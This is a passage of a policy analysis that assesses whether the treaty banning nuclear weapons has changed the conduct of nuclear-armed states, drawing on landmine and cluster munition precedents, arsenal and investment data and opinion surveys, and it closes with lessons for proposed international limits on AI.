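The International Court of Justice held France to its 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests because it thought France had chosen to be bound. Customary law can bind countries that haven't chosen to be. It forms when countries generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. That belief is hard to prove for nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, but the nuclear powers say this is because the circumstances that might justify using one have not arisen.

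A treaty can help a customary rule to form if countries that haven't joined it also start to follow its rule. But the International Court of Justice held in 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed, that the countries following the rule must include those whose interests are specially affected. Countries with nuclear weapons are arguably the most affected by a nuclear ban.

If a customary rule did form, a persistent objector could still escape it. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, summarised the conditions in 2018. The country must object while the rule is still forming, state its objection clearly to other countries, and keep it up. The nuclear powers repeat their objections because other governments might read silence as acceptance, and repeating them takes little effort. Five of them denied in a joint statement in October 2018 that the ban contributes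 to customary law, and NATO denied it again in December 2020. Objecting does not work against the few rules that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide, but a ban that every nuclear-armed state rejects is far from having that status.

In December 1994, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found by eleven votes to three that neither treaties nor custom contained a complete ban. Advisory opinions are not binding but carry weight as statements of the law. The judges thought the zone treaties might foreshadow a general prohibition but did not amount to one. They also noted that the nuclear powers had kept exceptions when they joined the Latin American and South Pacific protocols, and that the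 zones' members had not objected. OPANAL did not start its campaign against the Latin American declarations until 18 years after the opinion.

The International Court of Justice held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether either would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake. Seven judges voted for this conclusion and seven against, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie. Three of the opponents thought the conclusion too permissive, so ten of the fourteen judges considered nuclear use at least generally unlawful.

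One of those three, Judge Shahabuddeen, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) that if nuclear use could ever be lawful, it would be only in such an emergency, so the Court had failed to answer the main question. This criticism is fair, because the nuclear powers justify their arsenals by that same emergency.

The opinion is still useful to opponents of nuclear weapons because the law of armed conflict already binds the nuclear powers, even if they reject a ban. The American government told its planners in 2013 that nuclear war plans must comply with that law and must not deliberately target civilians. But the government that launches a weapon also judges whether the launch is lawful, and no court could rule in time to stop it.

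### Stigma and the nuclear taboo

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how a norm spreads. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. The norm tends to reach a tipping point when roughly a third of all countries have adopted it. Other governments then join quickly, largely because they want approval and fear becoming outcasts. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

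To reach the tipping point, a norm needs enough early supporters, including some "critical states", without which it cannot achieve its purpose. About 60 governments backed a landmine ban by mid-1997, and Britain and France, which had both produced mines, came out in favour that year. In December 122 countries signed the treaty. More than a third of the world's countries are parties to the nuclear ban, but none has nuclear weapons or hosts an ally's.

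The best-known argument that a norm has restrained a nuclear power is Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Tannenwald compares the American decision to bomb Japan in 1945 with later decisions not to use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation cannot easily explain American restraint, though in Vietnam officials also had to consider Soviet and Chinese reactions. The officials' own statements are better evidence of a norm. In March 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which strongly suggests that it was limiting their options.

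Practical reasons also mattered. Korea had few good targets, and the Air Force wanted to save its bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. The Eisenhower example limits how much any treaty can be credited for the taboo, since the taboo was already inconvenient to a president 14 years before the Latin American zone treaty opened for signature.

Survey experiments suggest that the American public does not share the taboo very deeply. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both strikes, but the researchers varied the odds of success between groups. About 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike when each had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, and about 51% did when the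 conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war in which a US invasion of Iran had stalled. The president could send troops on to Tehran, with 20,000 American deaths expected, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill two million. In both versions, around 60% said they would approve if the president chose the bomb.

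These results are hard to reconcile with a strict taboo, which people would keep even when the forbidden weapon works better. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that Americans were not unusual, since many people in Britain, France and Israel also put military effectiveness first.

Other researchers have challenged what the surveys show. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the conventional-bombing version of the Iran survey and found that support for the bombing fell when the questions first raised law or ethics, both of which would come up in a real debate about a nuclear strike. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined 26 declassified American wargames and found that the players, mostly officials and experts, were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public is in surveys.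 The wargames are closer to the decision Tannenwald studied, which presidents and their advisers make. The surveys are better evidence about whether voters would stop them from using nuclear weapons, and suggest that voters probably would not.

### Denying the weapons a place or a supplier

Members of a treaty can obstruct a state that never joined, even if that state does not care what they think. They can refuse to host its weapons, close their ports to it, stop investing in its weapons manufacturers, or leave joint operations. A refusal hinders the state only if it has no good alternative. New Zealand's port ban had little effect on the US Navy because the Navy had good alternatives.

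The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has partly constrained the United States, which never joined it. Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode at first and kill people later. The United States removed its stocks of these weapons from Norway and Britain in 2010 because both countries had joined the treaty, and so lost storage space there. But the treaty did not stop it from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, starting in 2023. Some of them crossed the territory of at least one member, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *CMC Statement on Universalization* (2025). The treaty also allows members to take part in military operations with countries that have not joined, a provision American allies insisted on.

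Campaigners had more success with manufacturers for a time. Many banks and pension funds stopped investing in companies that made cluster munitions. Textron, the last American producer, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get exports approved. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too. But the Cluster Munition Coalition (2026) reported that Israel had since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. The American military had found a supplier in another country outside the treaty, although the search probably delayed it.

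### Courts, legislatures and voters

A rule can also work through a powerful country's own institutions, even if its government never accepted the rule. Of these institutions, courts have been the least useful on nuclear weapons. In 1999 a Scottish judge, Margaret Gimblett, ordered the acquittal of three women who had thrown equipment from a nuclear submarine research barge into a loch. Their defence relied partly on the 1996 advisory opinion. Scotland's High Court rejected that reasoning in 2001, although the acquittals stood. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by the Marshall Islands over the NPT's disarmament clause, holding that such questions belong to the president and Congress.

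Legislatures have done more. The US Congress halted exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty. Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote that policy, also took part in the treaty talks, according to The Washington Post's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Congress later barred exports of cluster munitions whose bomblets fail more than 1% of the time. President Joe Biden used a national security waiver to send such weapons to Ukraine in July 2023, and the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an attempt to stop him. The law still forced him to justify an exception in public. Russia and China have no legislature or courts that could force their leaders to do the same.

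### What the military powers did about landmines

Campaigners and mid-sized governments made the landmine and cluster munition treaties in much the same way as the nuclear ban, after talks that required consensus had produced too little. The landmine treaty requires members to stop using antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten (Landmine Monitor, 2025). Britain and France joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

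The United States nevertheless followed much of the landmine treaty for over two decades. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that it made no new mines, transferred no banned ones until 2024 and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. Its official policy kept changing:

| Year | American policy on antipersonnel mines |
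|---|---|
| 2014 | President Barack Obama bans production and acquisition, then limits use to the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | President Donald Trump allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | The Trump administration lifts the geographic limit again |

The restrictive US landmine policies show some influence from the treaty. Obama's government announced its ban on production on the last day of the treaty's 2014 review conference, according to Just Security. Arms Control Today's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* reported that the Biden administration presented its policy in 2022 at another treaty meeting, which it attended as an observer, and that several members praised it. Roque's *US rolls back more permissive 2020 anti-personnel landmine policy* (2022) reported that the administration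 promised to align American conduct outside Korea with "key provisions" of the treaty. A government that did not care about the norm would have had no reason to seek approval at the members' meetings. The stigma mechanism predicts this behavior, and no court or supplier forced it.

Russia was much less restrained. It has laid antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine, and it has fired both old and newly developed cluster munitions there since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025). China is not known to have used antipersonnel mines since the treaty took effect, but its record is harder to interpret because it has fought no war in that time. The Cluster Munition Coalition found evidence of new cluster munition production in both countries.

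The treaties did better elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2024) credits the landmine treaty with a drop in production, the virtual end of transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. No country is known to have used cluster munitions after joining the convention that bans them. The number of victims is a poor test of either treaty. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes part of the rise to Syrians returning to already contaminated land.

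### Did the rules hold only while they were cheap?

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025. According to the ICRC, it was the first country to withdraw from a global humanitarian treaty. At least 47 governments condemned the decision. That summer Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty too, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five border Russia, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines.

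Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, because a member that gives notice of withdrawal while at war stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply.

American policy changed just as sharply on 2 December 2025, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called mines a "force multiplier" and let regional commanders approve their use anywhere in the world. Under the interim policy, the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, still renounces mines that stay live indefinitely, and every mine it activates must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. The memo cites a 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States has ratified, as a continuing legal obligation. So the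 United States kept the limits it had accepted by treaty, but dropped those it had borrowed from a treaty it never joined once a president no longer wanted them.

American forces may already have used mines again. The Washington Post (2026) reported that in March 2026 four munitions experts identified American anti-tank mines in photographs from a residential area near Shiraz in Iran. The landmine treaty does not cover mines meant for vehicles, as CBS News pointed out, so the photographs alone do not show that American forces used a banned weapon. But the system that scatters these mines also carries antipersonnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon which types it had used in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

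Much of this fits the view that states followed the rules only while they gave up little military advantage by doing so. Mines mainly help an army defend ground against a large attack, which American forces did not face in Iraq or Afghanistan. They might have faced one in Korea, and every president kept the option of using mines there. Biden sent mines to Ukraine when Russian infantry were advancing, and the five European members left when they began to fear an invasion.

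But military disadvantage does not fully explain how states treat limits on landmines. Norway borders Russia, as Finland does, but unlike Finland it chose to stay in the landmine treaty. Norway's border is short and lies in the far north, which makes staying easier but does not fully account for the difference. About 160 countries remain members, including some with wars on their territory. The American reversal is also hard to explain by military need alone. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told The Washington Post that the United States faces no threat for which mines are useful on balance. If Kimball is right, the Trump administration dropped a restriction that still had little military downside, and the attitudes of the people in office mattered more than the military situation.

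The treaties also made it more expensive to return to these weapons. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the mine ban treaty in 2012, so it now has to rebuild its stock, and the Pentagon had to buy new cluster munitions from Israel. The delay gives opponents of the weapons some time to change a government's mind, although a determined government can wait or pay for replacements.

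A ban on possessing nuclear weapons is a heavy burden from the start for a country that relies on them for its survival. Britain gave up landmines without changing its basic defence policy, but giving up Trident, its nuclear missile system, would change that policy. A norm against using nuclear weapons restricts Britain much less in almost every crisis. It would become a heavy burden mainly in the kind of emergency for which the Court left the legality of nuclear use undecided in 1996.

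## Has the prohibition treaty changed what nuclear-armed states do?

By December 2026 the prohibition treaty had been in force for almost six years. In that time the nuclear-armed states spent more on their arsenals every year, and the United States and Russia let their last treaty limits lapse. There is no good evidence that the ban restrained any of them. It has probably had some influence on how governments talk about nuclear threats, and on a few investors.

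The treaty's effect on each kind of conduct is best judged against what governments would probably have done if the UN conference had never adopted it. Comparing conduct before and after the treaty settles very little, because Russia invaded Ukraine thirteen months after it took effect. Military budgets would have risen with or without a ban, so opponents cannot fairly treat the build-up as proof that the treaty failed. Supporters cannot fairly credit the treaty with restraint that began decades earlier.

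### Warheads and money

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, their SIPRI yearbook chapter, that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from SIPRI's count of about 13,080 five years earlier. The total fell only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads. About 9,745 warheads were in military stockpiles and available for use, roughly 130 more than in January 2025.

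The table compares usable warheads in the month the treaty took effect with the latest estimates. The spending figures come from ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026).

| State | Usable warheads, January 2021 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Spending on nuclear weapons, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,495 | 4,400 | $9.5 billion |
| United States | 3,800 | 3,700 | $69.2 billion |
| China | 350 | 620 | $13.5 billion |
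| France | 290 | 290 | $7.7 billion |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | $12.6 billion |
| India | 156 | 190 | $2.8 billion |
| Pakistan | 165 | 170 | $1.5 billion |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | $1.2 billion |
| North Korea | 40–50 | 60 | $0.7 billion |

Some of the smaller changes reflect better information rather than new weapons, but China's arsenal has grown. The British and French figures will probably rise too. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in March 2021, less than two months after the prohibition treaty took effect. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads in March 2026 and said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

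The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19% more than the year before, and $471 billion over five years. These totals are rough. China publishes no figure, so ICAN assumes that nuclear weapons take 4% of its military budget, and the 7% rise it reports for China reflects only growth in that whole budget. The American figure matters most because the United States accounted for $12.4 billion of the $16.8 billion increase.

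Much of this money pays for programmes that governments decided on before the treaty existed. Britain began building its new missile submarines in 2016, and the American plan to replace nearly every part of its arsenal dates from the Obama years. Rising spending is therefore weak evidence against the treaty, because no government was likely to cancel a submarine already under construction because of it. Plans for later decades are better evidence of the treaty's effect. France expects its next missile submarines to serve into the 2090s, and ICAN estimates that the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, could still be in service after 2100. No nuclear-armed state has cited the treaty as a reason for shortening such a plan.

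Several programmes are badly delayed, but apparently not out of restraint. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and the US Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget. Kristensen and Korda blame Sentinel's problems on poor contractors and bad cost estimates, and Russia's on sanctions, weak industry and the demands of the Ukraine war.

### New places for the weapons

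More European governments have taken an interest in hosting an ally's nuclear weapons since 2021, even though the ban might have been expected to matter more in host countries than in nuclear-armed ones. Host governments answer to voters and have no arsenals of their own to destroy.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States had 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs, a new guided model, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft able to carry such bombs. The aircraft will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, its first since 1998. Polish officials have asked to host American weapons. Finland and Sweden have signalled that they might accept them in wartime, and both sent conventional aircraft to support NATO's annual nuclear exercise in October 2025.

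Belarus and Russia both say that Russian nuclear warheads are in Belarus, which would be Russia's first nuclear deployment abroad since the end of the Cold War. A depot near Asipovichy now has a rail transfer site, extra fencing and other features typical of nuclear storage. In December 2025, Russia showed its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile operating in Belarus. As of January 2026, however, Kristensen and Korda knew of no conclusive public images of the warheads.

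Fear of Russia and doubts about President Donald Trump's commitment to NATO explain the European decisions well enough, and the treaty would have had to be very influential to outweigh them. More countries might be hosting nuclear weapons without the treaty, but nobody has identified a government that wanted to host them and refused because of it.

### The end of New START and the pause in testing

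New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also required them to exchange data and admit each other's inspectors. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would observe the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

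Either country can now return stored warheads to missiles that are not fully loaded, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it has. SIPRI expects deployments on both sides to rise. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), Trump has also raised nuclear talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, and called the response very positive, but said China had made no commitments.

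The end of US-Russian arms control treaties is hard to connect to the ban. The United States had already left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START would probably have ended in much the same way without the ban, because the war in Ukraine had ruined relations between the two countries and many American officials wanted limits that included China.

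The pause in nuclear testing has lasted longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. North Korea's most recent test, which was also its largest, was in September 2017, about eight weeks after the UN conference adopted the ban. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions. Russia had just flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile and claimed a test of a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither involved a nuclear explosion. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would be "noncritical explosions", which check a weapon's other parts without setting off a nuclear chain reaction.

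Putin responded by asking his officials for proposals on preparing for tests. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. Even so, no country appears to have resumed explosive testing. SIPRI's June 2026 summary of nuclear dangers mentions several missile tests but no nuclear explosion, which it would almost certainly have included.

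The prohibition treaty explains little of the pause in nuclear testing, which began a generation earlier. The United States has other reasons not to resume testing. It can maintain its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, and because it has carried out more tests than any other country, a new round of testing would help its rivals catch up.

### What governments say about nuclear threats

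The treaty's best claim to influence concerns how states talk about nuclear threats. When its members met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Putin's warnings over Ukraine, they condemned "any and all nuclear threats", whatever the circumstances. Their declaration did not name Russia. At the NPT review conference that August, member states condemned specific threats by a nuclear-weapon state for the first time, according to the European Leadership Network (2023), a security think tank in London. In November, G20 leaders declared at their Bali summit that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". All six nuclear-armed states in the G20, including Russia, accepted the sentence.

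The Vienna meeting may plausibly have influenced the language adopted at the G20 summit in Bali. It produced one of the first multilateral statements on nuclear threats after the invasion, which gave other governments wording they could adapt. The European Leadership Network notes that many states repeated the Vienna wording at NPT meetings. Indonesia, which had signed the prohibition treaty, chaired the Bali summit, and two other G20 members, Mexico and South Africa, were parties to the treaty.

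But Russia's threats would have provoked condemnation even without the treaty. The UN Charter already forbids threats of force, and the General Assembly has passed resolutions against nuclear use for decades. The Bali sentence is also weaker than the Vienna one. Norway and Japan welcomed it although both rely on American nuclear weapons, so they evidently did not think it covered deterrence. The nuclear powers could accept the word "inadmissible" because each could apply it only to other states' threats. Western governments distinguish "defensive" threats, which they consider legitimate, from "offensive" ones like Russia's, while the treaty's members condemn both.

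It is less clear that the words restrained Russia. In December 2022 CIA director William Burns said he thought concerns raised by Xi and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi were having an effect on the Russians. If so, condemnation worked when it came from countries whose trade Russia needed, and neither China nor India has joined the treaty. Any effect was also limited, since Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024 to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

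The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a project on reactions to nuclear threats, and scheduled a side event, *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026), to present preliminary results at the treaty's first review conference. For this question, it would be most useful to know whether the treaty's members condemn threats more often than similar countries outside it, including threats by friendly governments. If condemnation rose everywhere, Russia's actions would explain the rise more easily than the treaty would.

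### Banks and pension funds

The treaty does not mention investment, but campaigners argue that lending to a company that makes nuclear weapons breaks the ban on assistance. Even banks in countries outside the treaty can choose not to lend to such companies. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* summarises a survey of 109 financial institutions that publicly exclude at least some producers. Of these, 55 exclude all producers from every financial product. The survey counted 35 institutions with any such policy in 2014, and more than 100 after the treaty took effect.

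The ban probably contributed to the growth, but it cannot explain all of it, because the growth began before the UN adopted the treaty. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, decided in January 2018 to sell its holdings in nuclear-weapon producers. Under its new policy, it considered, among other things, whether an international treaty aimed to eliminate the product. The NPT might also have met that test, but it was nearly fifty years old by then, and ABP acted six months after the UN adopted the ban.

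Muñoz wrote in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of institutions with large holdings in the industry, or large loans to it, had fallen by a quarter since 2021, to 260. PAX and ICAN's next count, *Investing in the Arms Race* (April 2026), found 301, which reversed about half of that fall. These institutions held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds of 25 producers, over $195 billion more than in the previous count. Part of that increase came from higher share prices, which raise the value of a fund's holdings even if it buys nothing. European defence shares had risen by 250% since early 2022, according to the pensions magazine IPE (2026).

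Loans and underwriting, where banks help companies raise new money, are a better measure of how much money producers can obtain. They fell by $6.2 billion to just under $270 billion in the earlier count, according to Salisbury CND's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb report launched today*. They then rose by $29.8 billion.

No producer appears to have been short of capital. When a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses money only if so many investors refuse to fund it that borrowing or issuing new shares becomes more expensive. Governments also pay for the weapons directly. ICAN found that the companies it studied earned at least $38 billion from nuclear weapons in 2025 and held at least $401 billion in outstanding contracts. China's producers are state-owned, so foreign pension funds have even less influence over them.

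Investors would have more power over a company that does only a little nuclear work. Nuclear work brought in 0.9% of Airbus's revenue in 2025 and 0.7% of Boeing's, so either company could lose more from unhappy shareholders than from giving up the contracts. The company that stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 was in a similar position, but none of the large nuclear contractors is known to have given up nuclear work.

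Norway will be an important test. Its sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, has excluded makers of nuclear-weapon components for more than twenty years, since long before the ban. News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reported that a state commission proposed on 15 October 2026 to let the fund invest in some of these companies. Jens Stoltenberg, who argued against the ban as NATO's secretary general, received the proposal as finance minister. Such a change could open 14 companies, together worth about $1 trillion, to the fund from 2027, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* (2026). The government plans a public consultation before parliament considers the matter.

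In its *Submission to the Gjedrem Committee on the Development of New Ethical Guidelines* (2026), ICAN urged the committee to keep the exclusion, warning that dropping it would send "a particularly harmful signal". The exclusion matters mainly as a signal, because the excluded companies can finance themselves without Norway.

Some investors are trying to separate conventional defence from nuclear weapons. The Danish fund AkademikerPension readmitted several arms makers with small nuclear businesses but continued to exclude 46 others, including BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. Its representative said "we are not doing this to invest in nuclear weapons", according to Chief Investment Officer's *‘Imperialist Russia’ Causes Another European Fund to Reinstate Weapons Manufacturers*. The fund still thought it had to justify any link to nuclear weapons, which suggests that some stigma survives, though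 not enough to keep the readmitted companies out.

### Does the public want to join?

Polls in countries protected by American nuclear weapons often find large majorities for the ban. Survey experiments are a better test of how firm that support is, because researchers can show randomly assigned groups different arguments and compare their answers.

*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, reports a survey of 1,333 people in Japan. About 75% supported joining the treaty and about 18% were opposed. Some respondents also read policy arguments or information meant to create social pressure, but neither turned the majority against the treaty. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by the same researchers, reports an experiment with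 about 1,200 Americans. Roughly two thirds supported the treaty before hearing the case against it, and official-style criticism reduced that support.

Neither experiment tests whether the treaty changed anyone's mind. Opposition to nuclear weapons was widespread in Japan long before 2017, and most Japanese people would probably have told a pollster they supported abolition even if the question hadn't mentioned a treaty. Expressing support in a survey also commits a person to nothing. Few voters choose a government based on this issue, and Japan's refusal even to observe the members' meetings has not visibly hurt its ruling party.

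Michal Onderco and colleagues (2021) found in *When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* that support in the Netherlands depended heavily on whether allies and nuclear-armed states would join too, a condition close to the Dutch government's position. After the invasion of Ukraine, Onderco, Smetana and Etienne (2023) found in *Hawks in the Making?* that Dutch and German respondents had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence. In a June 2022 poll for the German broadcaster ARD, 52% wanted American nuclear weapons to stay in Germany, while a year earlier 57% had wanted them removed. If opinion can change that much in a year, governments have little reason to treat support for the ban as a lasting demand.

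### How long is long enough?

Defenders of the treaty reply that five or six years is too short to judge a norm. The landmine treaty partly supports them, since the United States did not renounce production until 2014, 17 years after other countries signed. Nuclear weapons matter far more to their owners than mines do, so a ban on them should take longer to work. The war in Ukraine also came at a very bad time for a new disarmament treaty.

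This is a fair reply to anyone who expected smaller arsenals by now. But defenders could use it to excuse any result, so they should say in advance what would change their minds. The ban is supposed to influence allies and investors first and the nuclear powers only later. Allies and investors should start changing their behavior well before any warheads are eliminated. If they don't, that would count against the theory, even if it is too early to judge the arsenals.

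Lack of time would no longer be a convincing explanation for the treaty's lack of effect if, by the mid-2030s, no country under an ally's nuclear protection has joined, no current host has returned the bombs on its territory, Britain and perhaps Poland have become hosts without the treaty affecting debate in their parliaments, and banks have kept dropping their exclusions on nuclear-weapons investments. By then the treaty would have been in force for about as long as the landmine treaty had been when Obama changed American policy. It would be an even worse sign if members left under military pressure, as five European countries left the landmine treaty, although no member of the ban is known to have left so far.

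We could learn the answer much sooner if a government made a serious nuclear threat. If that government were friendly with many of the treaty's members and most of them said nothing, the ban would have failed in the one area where it has arguably made a difference, which is how its members respond to such threats.

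## What does the nuclear record suggest for AI red lines?

Campaigners for international limits on AI already cite the prohibition treaty as a model, although it has had little visible effect on the nuclear powers. AI resembles the nuclear case in that a few countries and companies lead, most governments do not expect to catch up, and the United States and Russia have opposed several attempts at common rules. But some middle powers (countries with real influence but no leading AI company) make things that AI developers cannot do without. States without nuclear weapons rarely had anything comparable to withhold from a nuclear power.

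### The proposals so far

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual session. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI, or that no AI system may do. The organisers do not endorse a particular list, but their examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and deploying systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

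The organisers point to the landmine treaty and the prohibition treaty as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers" can write binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to join. They are right, but the two treaties support very different expectations about how much such rules affect the powers that stay out. The landmine treaty influenced American policy for about two decades, while the prohibition treaty has not yet influenced any arsenal.

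The campaign suggested that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing governments could start them with a joint statement. Neither appears to have happened by early December. The Assembly did approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a November draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI passed in committee by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the European Union and the United States objected. Any coalition of middle powers would need European members, who evidently will not support every UN text on AI.

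Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose a more forceful pact in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members would jointly monitor AI development and restrict exports of chips and other key supplies to every country outside the pact, including the superpowers. The aim is to press those countries to stop trying to build AI far more capable than people.

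Some of the people who build AI now ask for limits on it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline a law that would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Nuclear-weapon contractors have never campaigned for anything similar, but these appeals still depend on the US government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

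### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond and carry their orders to the forces. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself.

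Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led the effort behind the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). All six are parties to the prohibition treaty. The Assembly voted on two related resolutions the same day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote figures.

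| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China, India and Pakistan abstained on the nuclear command resolution, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore research school, summarise the states' explanations in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command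 systems, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan thought the text too narrow, because nuclear weapons and AI also interact in other ways.

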